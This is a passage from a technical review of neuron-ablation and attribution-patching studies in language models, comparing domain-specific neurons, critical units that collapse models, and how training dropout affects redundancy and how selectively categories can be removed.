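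aᵢ = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)) · ∂m/∂hᵢ

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and the gradient ∂m/∂hᵢ is the rate at which m changes as the neuron's activity changes.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 2.0 on "86 + 15" and 0.5 on "86 + 16", and the gradient of m with respect to the neuron is 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, so replacing its value on "86 + 15" with its value on "86 + 16" should lower m by about 0.6. If m was 2.0, the model's probability of choosing 101 over 102 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.80. A second neuron whose activity differs by 4 but whose gradient is 0.01 has an attribution of only 0.04. Ranking neurons by how much their activity differs between the two problems could put the second neuron first, although it barely affects the answer.

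The method scores every neuron for a given pair using two forward passes and one backward pass. Testing each neuron directly in a 24-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 million passes.

This gradient-based estimate is also an approximation, because it assumes that a neuron's effect is linear. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(h − 1), where h is the neuron's activation, and the gradient is taken at h = 0.5. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, even though raising h to 2.0 would raise the next layer's output by 1. Integrated gradients, a slower variant, averages the gradient over steps between the two values of h. In this example the average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the change in h, 1.5, gives the correct answer of 1.

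*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring units on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when computing gradients, nearly always did better than integrated gradients with ten steps and needed only one backward pass. The choice of unit mattered even more. Under integrated gradients, a set of feed-forward neurons could account for the model's behaviour as well as a set of entries of the layer's output FF(x) about 100 times larger. The function σ acts on each neuron separately but not on single entries of FF(x), and this can encourage individual neurons to take on distinct roles during training.

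### Forty-six tasks in six models

The largest study of this kind comes from Han and colleagues at MIT. They used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They sorted the tasks into four domains, each of which relies on a different network in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing "are" after "the keys" or forming the plural of an invented word.
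- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), covering arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short Python programs.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether a rubber duck floats.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how Ali feels after winning a competition.

For each task, they took the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest attributions, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

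Then they ablated one task's neurons while the model did another task, replacing each neuron's activity with its value on the altered version of the problem the model was solving. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. A model had to answer both versions of a problem correctly to score, so chance accuracy was 25%.

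| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The gap between same-domain and other-domain losses appeared in all six models, and same-domain losses ranged from 18.2 to 26.4 points. Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop a modular organisation like the brain's.

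The evidence that neurons are specialised is strong. Removing language neurons affected other language tasks about 44 times as much as it affected reasoning. The evidence for four modules is weaker, partly because the headline average of 25.9 gives most weight to formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs of tasks. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1.

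The overlaps are also modest in absolute terms. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, roughly 60 times what two random sets would. "Modules" here are loose clusters of tasks with some neurons in common, rather than a single block of neurons for each domain.

### How much social reasoning was left

Social reasoning lost only 7.9 points, and the difference from other domains was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The six models averaged 0.83 on social tasks before ablation, so this loss leaves a retained fraction of about 86%.

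The 7.9-point loss measures how much performance on one social task drops when the model loses the neurons for another, such as moral judgement without the neurons for telling a boss from a subordinate. Han and colleagues excluded the effect of removing a task's neurons on that same task, since some loss there was certain. The result doesn't show that social reasoning is robust, because a small loss could mean either that social reasoning has many backups or that the nine social tasks have little to do with one another. To find out whether the whole category survives, a researcher would have to remove the neurons for all the social tasks except one and test the one left out.

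How much survives depends even more on the value that replaces each neuron's activation. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation and with zero ablation. The table shows how many points the model lost on other tasks in the same domain and, in brackets, on other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
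| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Same-domain losses were larger than cross-domain losses with all three replacements, so the specialisation is not an artefact of one method. But the losses under mean ablation were about a tenth to a third of those under counterfactual ablation. With mean ablation, which removes the neurons' information about the problem without favouring the wrong answer, the model could still do most of the tasks in every domain.

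### Who chose the four domains

Han and colleagues used brain research to assign tasks to domains before looking at the neurons, though they acknowledge that brain-imaging studies have not covered many of the tasks. Fixing the groups in advance prevents researchers from choosing groups that fit their results. But tasks in the same group may also resemble each other in ways unrelated to the domain.

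They checked this by using an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the chosen domains and 0 is chance, these clusters scored 0.78. Clusters based on the meaning of the prompts scored 0.39 at best. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts could explain, although this effect was much smaller when similarity was measured from whole sentences instead of single words.

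These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Five of the eight language tasks depend on singular and plural forms, and all nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may simply promote numbers or plural endings. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, different kinds of grammatical agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammar. Contrasts with quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few") shared almost no units, even with one another. A language domain with more quantifiers and fewer plurals might not have formed a cluster.

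Prompt format is another possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples followed by the question. Three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. Comparing those three with the physical tasks and with the other six social tasks would show whether layout or subject matters more.

The comparison with GPT-2 addresses part of this worry. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which scored 0.77 on language but between 0.03 and 0.09 on the three kinds of reasoning. Those scores are below chance because GPT-2 tended to favor the same answer for both versions of a problem, which never counts as correct. Its neurons showed only weak clustering, and most of that disappeared when they left out the language tasks. So the datasets do not produce the four clusters by themselves. But GPT-2 would also lack clusters if they reflected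 the type of answer, because a model that ignores the difference between two problems would not be expected to promote different answers.

Han and colleagues also kept only problems that the intact model solved in both versions, and dropped any task on which it solved fewer than 60%. This guards against floor effects, which spoiled Caiado and Hahsler's reasoning scores, but it also limits the conclusion to problems that are fairly easy for the model. Only one of the six models passed the threshold for multiplying and dividing three numbers written as words. The paper illustrates why modules might be useful with a detective novel, which requires a reader to deal with deduction, motives and bullet trajectories at once. None of the 46 tasks combines domains this way, and such tasks would be a harder test of whether the domains are separate.

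### Two meanings of "language neurons"

AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units cannot understand any task given in words. Han and colleagues found that removing language neurons lowered scores on reasoning tasks by less than half a point, but these neurons were very different from the units AlKhamissi and colleagues removed.

Comparing a model's responses to sentences and to made-up words picks out units that respond to language of any kind. Setting one of these units to zero after a block also erases whatever earlier layers had added to that entry of the vector. Han and colleagues instead compare pairs of grammatical sentences, such as "the actress stands" and "the actresses stand", so the neurons they pick out mostly affect which grammatical form the model uses. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the other sentence in the pair leaves the rest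 of the model's English intact.

Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model correctly wrote that the heated band would be weaker, but made errors in grammar and word formation. When they instead zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong physics. This is a double dissociation, but it comes from a single example that they chose as an illustration.

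### Keeping only the chosen neurons

Ablating a set of neurons tests whether a model needs them, and ablating all the others tests whether that set is enough. Arora and colleagues ran both tests on subject-verb agreement, measuring the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. When they left about 200 feed-forward neurons intact (counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence) and fixed the others at their means, almost all of the preference remained. When they ablated those 200 and left the others intact, almost none remained. In this case, the effect of ablation depended on which neurons they removed rather than how many.

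In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used the second kind of test to compare five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as grammar and word structure, with five that depend on using it, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They looked for each task's circuit in each of five models. A circuit is the smallest set of connected components that can do the task when the rest of the model is ablated, and it usually contains no more than 5% of the model.

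Circuits for form and use overlapped little, but so did circuits for different form tasks, so there was no common "grammar network". The separation between form and use was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran one task using only another task's circuit. Circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on tasks of use, and circuits for use did better on other tasks of use.

Redundancy could explain how two circuits with few parts in common can do the same job. Suppose a model has two routes for working out whether a subject is plural. The smallest circuit needs only one of them, so a search for it may find the first route for one task and the second for another. The circuits then look separate, although either could do both tasks. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two categories rely on different mechanisms. A category can also survive the loss of its own circuit if the model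 can use the other route.

### Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons linked to parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word had to be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and used integrated gradients to score the neurons in each layer. For each part of speech they kept the 100 neurons per layer that most often scored highly. They then dropped any neuron whose high scores were split among the four parts of speech in about the same proportions as the sentences were. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

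Disabling all of these neurons changed the part of speech of the model's next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Next word | Changed, chosen neurons disabled | Changed, random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

Nouns seem to survive best, but the experiment cannot establish that, because a damaged model that wrote nouns too often would produce the same ranking. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also appear to have disabled the neurons for all four parts of speech together, so they did not test whether noun neurons matter more for nouns than for verbs. Many of the neurons served more than one part of speech anyway. Before the last step there were about 6,600 neurons, compared with the 12,800 there would have been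 without sharing.

The larger problem is that they did not report what else removing the neurons did. A model that writes gibberish will often produce a next word with a different part of speech. The comparison with random neurons shows that the chosen ones are important, but not that they are important for grammar in particular.

### Why random neurons are a weak control

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* shows how much those two claims can differ. In it, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the few units that matter most to everything a model does. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activity changed, and zeroed them one by one in that order until perplexity rose tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guesses evenly among N tokens has a perplexity of N.

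Zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely impair the models. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than a billion units by the study's count, zeroing three raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. After units were zeroed, three models of roughly 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, code, facts and following instructions.

A researcher looking for tool neurons might ablate a set that happens to include those three units. The model would then fail every question about tools, but do fine when she ablated random sets of the same size. If each set contains 1% of all units, a random one will include all three critical units only about once in a million draws. Her result would look highly specific to tools, even though ablating her set left the model unable to do anything.

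Random neurons are also a weak control because many feed-forward neurons are nearly inactive on most inputs, so zeroing them changes little. A fairer control matches each chosen neuron with another in the same layer that has a similar average activity, a similar spread of activity and an output direction wᵢ of similar length. The two sets then contribute about equally to the running vector, so any extra harm from removing the chosen set is more likely to come from losing the information it carries.

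The number of control sets also matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three random sets per model, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four. With three control sets, chosen neurons that are no more important than random ones would still have a 25% chance of causing the most harm when removed from any one model. With 99 control sets, the chance would be 1%.

Even matching on activity might not have revealed the critical units. When Qin and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 most active units in three large models, perplexity rose far less than when they zeroed the few units they had identified as critical. To detect such a set, a researcher has to test the effect of removing it on other categories.

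### What the collapse measures

Most of the critical units are entries of the layer's output, FF(x), rather than feed-forward neurons. Qin and colleagues found that ablating units inside the layer did much less damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the top 100 of these units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5, and removing the top 1,000 raised it to 498. Removing four critical entries of the output raised it to 387,000.

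Much of the collapse is probably due to spoofing, where the ablated units pass misleading values to later layers, and not to a loss of information. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three units raised perplexity from 10 to more than 10²¹. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 256,000, so the damaged model gave the correct tokens far less probability than even guessing would. This may be because the units normally hold large, fairly constant values that later layers rely on. Qin and colleagues tried to rule out unusual values by repeating the test at higher numerical precision, but that rules out only rounding errors, since a unit can have an unusually large value at any precision. Replacing each unit's value with its mean would be a better test, because it would do little harm if the values hardly vary.

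The benchmark scores of zero don't show that the models lost their knowledge either. One of the tests, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. For another test, MMLU-Pro, the scoring program accepted only the exact wording "The answer is", followed by a letter in brackets.

### Damage in both directions

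To show that some neurons are specific to a category, a researcher needs at least four measurements: how ablating category A's neurons affects A and B, and how ablating category B's neurons affects A and B. Han and colleagues make these measurements for every pair of domains. Their design also provides a better control than random neurons, because the neurons for another task are also influential and were selected by the same method.

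Haider and colleagues' results show that a single measurement can be misleading. They had Llama-3.2-3B sort news stories into four topics and zeroed the 30% of units in a late layer that were most active for one topic.

| Topic whose units they zeroed | Loss on that topic (points) | Average loss on the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 99.5 | 53.0 |
| Sports | 87.0 | 61.5 |
| Business | 89.5 | 79.5 |
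| Science and technology | 97.5 | 69.8 |

Removing the units identified for business stories hurt performance on the other topics nearly as much, so testing only business stories would make these units look specific to business. Haider and colleagues attribute this wider damage to polysemantic units. When GPT-2 sorted film reviews into positive and negative, more than 60% of the top units for one class were also top units for the other, whereas two random samples, each containing 30% of the units, would be expected to share only 30% of their units.

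They proposed zeroing a unit only when its value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target topic, because many shared units had different typical values for different topics. In GPT-2, removing "world" this way reduced the average loss on the other topics from 23.1 points to 1.9, while the loss on world stories stayed at about 92. The improvement was much smaller in Llama, where the other topics still lost between 34.5 and 65.5 points, probably because the ranges for different topics overlap or because so many zeros disrupt later layers.

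This method makes removal more selective partly by definition. When business is the category being removed, a unit with distinct values for business and sports stays on for sports stories, so the damage depends on the story's topic. The result shows that the values of shared units carry information about the topic, but not that each topic has its own set of units.

### Several doses

Removing more neurons usually makes the damage less specific. Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation on Qwen2.5-32B and varied how many neurons they removed. These figures weight the four domains equally.

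| Share of neurons ablated | Loss on same domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The most specialised neurons rank highest, so larger sets include a greater share of neurons that several domains use. A claim that a model's domains are "ten times" more sensitive to their own neurons is therefore true only for one set size. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested language at four set sizes but reasoning and social understanding only at 1%, so a smaller or larger set might have given clearer results for those two.

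Damage can also jump sharply when one more unit is removed. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-3B. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 13.5 to at most 13.7, zeroing any three raised it to between 15 and 30, and zeroing all four raised it to 387,000. Ablating the units one at a time would therefore have made each seem dispensable, and stopping at three would have made the damage seem mild.

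## Comparing models trained with different dropout rates

Dropout during training should discourage a model from depending on a few units, as Llama-3.2-3B depends on its four critical units. If any unit may be missing at any step, a network that relies on a small fixed group will keep making mistakes, and training will correct them. The dropout rate should therefore affect which concepts survive later neuron ablation.

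There are two opposite predictions about how dropout during training affects a concept's resistance to ablation. One is that dropout makes a model keep copies of a concept in many neurons, so the concept survives more damage and is hard to remove on purpose. The other is that dropout discourages features from overlapping, so neurons specialise and a researcher can remove a category while leaving the rest of the model largely intact.

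### Why dropout could do either

Both predictions follow from the noise that dropout adds. Suppose a layer has n neurons and represents each feature as a direction of length 1, spread evenly over all of them. The next layer reads a feature by adding up the neurons' values, weighted by that direction, so an active feature normally gives a reading of 1. Dropout at rate p, with the usual rescaling, keeps the average reading at 1 but gives it a variance of

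p / ((1 − p)n)

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of a feature's value, relative to its mean, is 0.33 if the feature is on a single neuron and 0.033 if it is spread evenly over 100 neurons. Spreading a feature out protects it from dropout noise, which is the argument for spare copies.

But the missing neurons also disturb the readings of every other feature that uses them, by the same amount each. If N features share the n neurons, the variance that one active feature causes, added up over all N readings, is

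(N/n) · p/(1 − p)

With 100 features on 100 neurons, the noise is 0.11, the same as if each feature had its own neuron. With 400 features it is 0.44. Dropout therefore adds more noise when superposition packs more features into the same neurons. A layer with spare neurons can reduce the noise by storing copies of its features, while a crowded layer can reduce it by storing fewer features. Nobody knows how crowded the layers of a large language model are, so we can't tell from the formula whether dropout would lead to more copies or fewer features.

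### Dropout in toy models

The small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list of features x into a shorter hidden vector h and then tries to rebuild the list. Adding dropout to the hidden vector gives

h = dropout(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

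With five rare features and two hidden units, a network trained without dropout represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the network represents at most four features, in two pairs. Each pair lies along one hidden unit, with its two features pointing in opposite directions. The network also reconstructs its input less accurately with dropout, but lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the reduced superposition, because a network without dropout that reached only the same accuracy still had much more. However, when features are common and differ in importance, dropout slightly increases superposition.

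Dropout also changes whether features line up with single units. Without it, nothing ties a feature to a particular unit. If Q is any rotation, replacing W with QW leaves the output unchanged, because

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW

Dropout inserts a random mask R, and the resulting product WᵀQᵀRQW depends on Q, so some orientations work better than others. In networks with two hidden units and features that each appear in 20% of inputs, the strongest feature was equally likely to point in any direction without dropout. At dropout rates above about 50%, it lined up with one of the units. At low rates, it tended to line up with a unit less often than without dropout.

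The low-rate result is a problem for explaining language models this way, because their usual dropout rate is 0.1. A small calculation with two features and two units suggests a reason for the result. Only one feature is active, at a value of 1, and there is no rescaling. If each feature has its own unit, dropout erases the active one with probability p, so the expected squared error is p. If both features are spread evenly over both units, losing one unit halves the active feature and produces a false signal of half strength in the other. Half of these false signals are negative, and ReLU removes them. The expected error is then 0.75p + 0.25p², which at a rate of 0.1 is 0.078 instead of 0.1. With four features in opposite pairs, one false signal is always positive and the advantage disappears.

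In a real feed-forward layer, the activation function σ already encourages features to align with neurons, so the toy result about alignment is more relevant where there is no activation function, as at the output of an attention layer.

### Cutting code out of a language model

Pochinkov and Schoots provide the best-known evidence from language models, although dropout was not their main subject. They wanted to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict general text. Their code came from GitHub, and their general text was the Pile with most of its GitHub code filtered out. They measured a neuron's importance on a dataset D by the average size of its activity:

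I(D, i) = (1/|D|) Σ |hᵢ(d)|, summed over every d in D

They then gave each neuron the score

sᵢ = I(code, i) / (I(text, i) + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron whose activity averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on text scores about 6. They removed the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model and repeated this for 50 steps, until no neurons were left. They recalculated because other parts of a model often take over from the ones removed, which also happens in models trained without dropout.

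In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on text had fallen by 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder. In image classifiers, birds were easy to separate from everything else. How selectively a category can be removed therefore depends on what the researcher is trying to keep.

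Pochinkov and Schoots summarised each model by the largest gap, at any of the 50 steps, between its drop in accuracy on code and its drop in accuracy on text. The table lists these gaps alongside the differences between the models.

| | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | RoBERTa-355M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Activation function σ | ReLU | GeLU | GeLU | GeLU |
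| Offsets (biases) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest gap, removing feed-forward neurons | 59.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Largest gap, removing attention neurons | 28.4 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

For feed-forward neurons, code was easier to separate from text in the three models trained with dropout than in Pythia. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to create redundancy and so make the two abilities harder to separate. They concluded that dropout may make neurons more task-specific.

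Redundancy and specialisation are compatible, so their original expectation was not quite right. A model could store what it knows about code in 100 neurons, all carrying the same information and none doing anything else. Removing a random tenth of the model's neurons would barely affect its knowledge of code, while removing those 100 would erase that knowledge without affecting its English. OPT's high separability is therefore no evidence against redundancy, since the redundant copies may all be in neurons that specialise in code.

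The comparison also can't isolate the effect of dropout. Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without it, so anything else unusual about Pythia could explain its lower score. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, about a tenth of which is code, so Pythia learned code and prose from the same mixture that supplied the general-text test. Meta trained Galactica largely on scientific writing. RoBERTa is much smaller than the others and learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block receive the same input, whereas in OPT the feed-forward layer receives a vector already updated by attention. The comparison includes only one trained model of each kind, so we can't tell whether a second Pythia with different starting weights would have scored 46 or 56.

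The scoring method is another possible cause. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on ordinary text has zero importance there, so even slight activity on code gives it a very large score. GeLU lets small negative values through, which makes the ratio less extreme. Pochinkov and Schoots tried three other measures of importance, such as how often a neuron is active. The choice of measure made little difference for feed-forward neurons in OPT but a substantial difference in Galactica. A low gap may therefore mean that the wrong neurons were selected, rather than that code and text share the same ones.

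### Feed-forward against attention neurons

Comparing two kinds of neuron within the same model is fairer, because both were trained on the same data. Removing feed-forward neurons gave a larger gap than removing attention neurons by 31.2 points in OPT, 16.8 in RoBERTa and 10.7 in Galactica, but a gap 0.4 points smaller in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots call feed-forward removal "marginally more effective" in Pythia, but that is true only of another measure in their appendix, which ignores the 50 most common tokens and stops after 20 steps. They suggest that the feed-forward neurons specialised because those layers had dropout in training, and that adding dropout to attention neurons might have the same effect.

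ReLU could account for some of OPT's advantage, but not for the difference between Galactica and Pythia, which both use GeLU. A more basic problem for the dropout explanation is where dropout is usually applied. One standard arrangement, dating back to the original transformer, applies dropout to the output of each attention and feed-forward layer just before the model adds it to the running vector. Fornasiere and colleagues followed this arrangement closely in their experiments. It switches off entries of FF(x), not the neurons hᵢ that Pochinkov and Schoots removed, and it treats attention layers the same way. If Meta trained OPT like this, dropout gives no obvious reason for feed-forward neurons to specialise more than attention neurons.

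### Language models that differ only in dropout

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compares two versions of Pythia 160M, trained identically except that one had dropout on the running vector. The researchers expected the dropout version to store information redundantly and looked for signs of this in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token.

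If two entries of that vector are exact copies and the matrix weights them equally, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. Redundancy should therefore create directions that barely affect the output. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly different directions affect its output, and they were generally lower in the model trained with dropout. The difference was largest for about the ten smallest values.

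This supports the prediction of spare copies, and here dropout is the only known difference between the models. But ten directions are a small part of a vector with 768 entries, and the researchers compared only one model of each kind. The finding also concerns the running vector, so it doesn't show whether feed-forward neurons hold copies of anything, and the researchers didn't ablate any categories.

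Larger experiments have compared several dropout rates in BERT and in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for a single pass over its text. Models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar on BLiMP, answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training also gave worse results than not using it.

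The models trained without dropout were also easier to edit with MEND, a method that turns the gradient for one corrected fact into a change in the weights. Dropout made no difference to editing with ReFT, which changes a model's internal vectors rather than its weights. If dropout had concentrated each fact in a few dedicated neurons, changing the weights should have become easier. The MEND result fits better with dropout spreading facts across many neurons, but it is weak evidence because an edit can fail for many reasons unrelated to where a fact is stored. These results come from intact and edited models, so they don't show which categories would survive ablation.

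Developers now rarely use dropout when pretraining large language models. They usually train on so much text that most of it is used only once, which leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found in *STLM Engineering Report* that dropout still helps language models with fewer than 100 million parameters when they overfit a small dataset, and that it may improve the fit somewhat even when data are plentiful.

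Anyone comparing ablation studies has to check how old the models are, because BERT, RoBERTa and OPT were pretrained with dropout and most recent large models were not. A category that survives the loss of half of BERT's neurons may not survive the same loss in a current model, even if both models store it in much the same way.

### Image networks at ten dropout rates

*Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness* describes the most thorough test of dropout and lesions. Researchers trained ten copies of AlexNet, an early image network, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The only planned difference was the dropout rate in two wide layers near the end, which ran from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. All ten networks learned the task. Their accuracies were within 10% of each other, and a rate of 0.5 gave the best result.

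The researchers then removed between 0 and 95% of the units in the first of those two layers, using ten random selections for each amount, and recorded the share of the original accuracy that remained. Up to a dropout rate of about 0.7, networks trained with more dropout withstood larger lesions. At higher rates, they became fragile again under large lesions. The units' activity also became more correlated as the dropout rate rose, so fewer independent directions accounted for most of it, as expected if the units were redundant.

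The rise in resistance is convincing because it continues over several rates. *Dropout during inference as a model for neurological degeneration* also reports that training a captioning network with dropout at 0.2 helped it withstand dropout while generating captions. The exact peak is less certain because only one network was trained at each rate. The error bars cover variation between lesions but not between training runs, so a repeat could easily put the best rate at 0.6 or 0.8.

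The 70% figure may not apply to language models, for two reasons. First, the AlexNets were trained on the same photographs 100 times with no other protection against overfitting, so the network without dropout may have been fragile partly because it had overfitted. A language model trained on its text only once doesn't have this problem. Second, the lesions were in the same layer that had dropout during training, so training had prepared the networks for almost exactly this kind of damage.

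Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that the dropout rate made almost no difference to redundancy, though they had expected more dropout to increase it. This at first seems to contradict the lesion results. They trained another image network, ResNet50, at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8. To measure redundancy, they kept a random subset of the neurons in its second-to-last layer, trained a new classifier on those neurons alone and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer.

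The two experiments measure different things. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each set of surviving neurons, so they measured whether those neurons still held the information. In the AlexNets, the later layers were not retrained, so accuracy also depended on whether those layers could work with the remaining units. Both results make sense if wide layers hold redundant information at any dropout rate and dropout mainly makes later layers less dependent on particular units. This is only a plausible explanation, because the networks and layers differ too. A researcher could easily test it by lesioning the AlexNets again and retraining only their final layers. If the network trained without dropout recovered most of its accuracy, its surviving units still held the information.

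Nanda and colleagues found that they could discard 90% of the neurons in an ordinary ResNet50 and keep at least 90% of its accuracy at telling apart ten broad classes, such as ships and horses. For 102 kinds of flower, they could discard only 20%. The number of classes probably isn't the whole explanation, because they could also discard 90% for 37 breeds of cat and dog. Within each task, the losses were concentrated in a few classes. The AlexNet results are averages over 1,000 classes, and a similar average for a language model could hide the complete loss of a few concepts.

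### The experiment still needed

To test how dropout affects categories in a language model, a researcher would train the same model on the same text in the same order at several dropout rates, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with several random seeds at each rate. She would also have to compare dropping the neurons hᵢ, which tests whether they specialise when they might be missing, with dropping entries of FF(x), which is the more usual arrangement.

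She would then damage every model in two ways, removing random neurons in one test and a category's own neurons in the other. She would need both tests to tell the two predictions apart.

| How the model stores a category | Random removal, as dropout increases | Removal of the category's own neurons, as dropout increases |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies in neurons that other categories share | The category survives better | Other categories suffer more |
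| Specialised neurons without copies | Little change | Other categories suffer less |
| Spare copies in specialised neurons | The category survives better | Other categories suffer less |

Models trained with more dropout will probably score lower on the tests before any damage. The retained fraction corrects for some of this, but a weaker model may also assign lower probability to its correct answers and lose them after less damage. The toy-model experiments suggest including, as a control, earlier checkpoints of models trained without dropout, chosen to match the accuracy of the dropout models.

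Removing the same number of neurons from each model does not guarantee equal damage. Li and Janson point out that zeros disrupt a model less if it was trained with dropout, so zero ablation could make such a model look more redundant than it is. Repeating the test with mean values would help show how much of the difference between models comes from this effect. Dropout may also change how active neurons are, which would affect the quality of any activity-based score used to choose a category's neurons. Attribution patching on the same items would provide a check on that choice.

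Critical units could distort the averages. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed about 1% of the feed-forward neurons and 1% of the attention neurons from Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score sometimes fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. Llama did not collapse when they removed only attention neurons, and OPT declined fairly smoothly. If dropout stops critical units from forming, it would raise every category's average survival without changing how the model stores any of them. The researcher should therefore look for critical units in each model first and report results with and without them.

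The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between training runs. If the gap between code and text has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, a study needs about four models at each dropout rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of dropout, and about 11 to detect a 5-point effect. Galactica and Pythia differed by 6.2 points, with one model of each.

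A first comparison could use existing public models. EleutherAI has released *pythia-160m-alldropout*, a version of the small Pythia trained with dropout, and *pythia-160m-attndropout*, which appears from its name to use dropout only in the attention layers. It has also released three versions of the standard model that differ from it only in their starting weights. Running the code-and-text test on all of these would show how much the gap varies by chance and whether the dropout models fall outside that range. Even if dropout had no effect, one dropout model would have a 20% chance of scoring higher than all four standard ones, so a positive result would justify training more models but would not be conclusive.

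## Testing whether a lost concept comes back

A model that can still name tools after a researcher has removed its tool neurons may have recovered in one of two ways. In self-repair, later layers make up for the missing neurons within the same run, without any change to the weights. Alternatively, the model may have relearned the concept through further training after the ablation. The concept looks undamaged in both cases, but only further training supplies it from outside the model.

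### Direct and total effects

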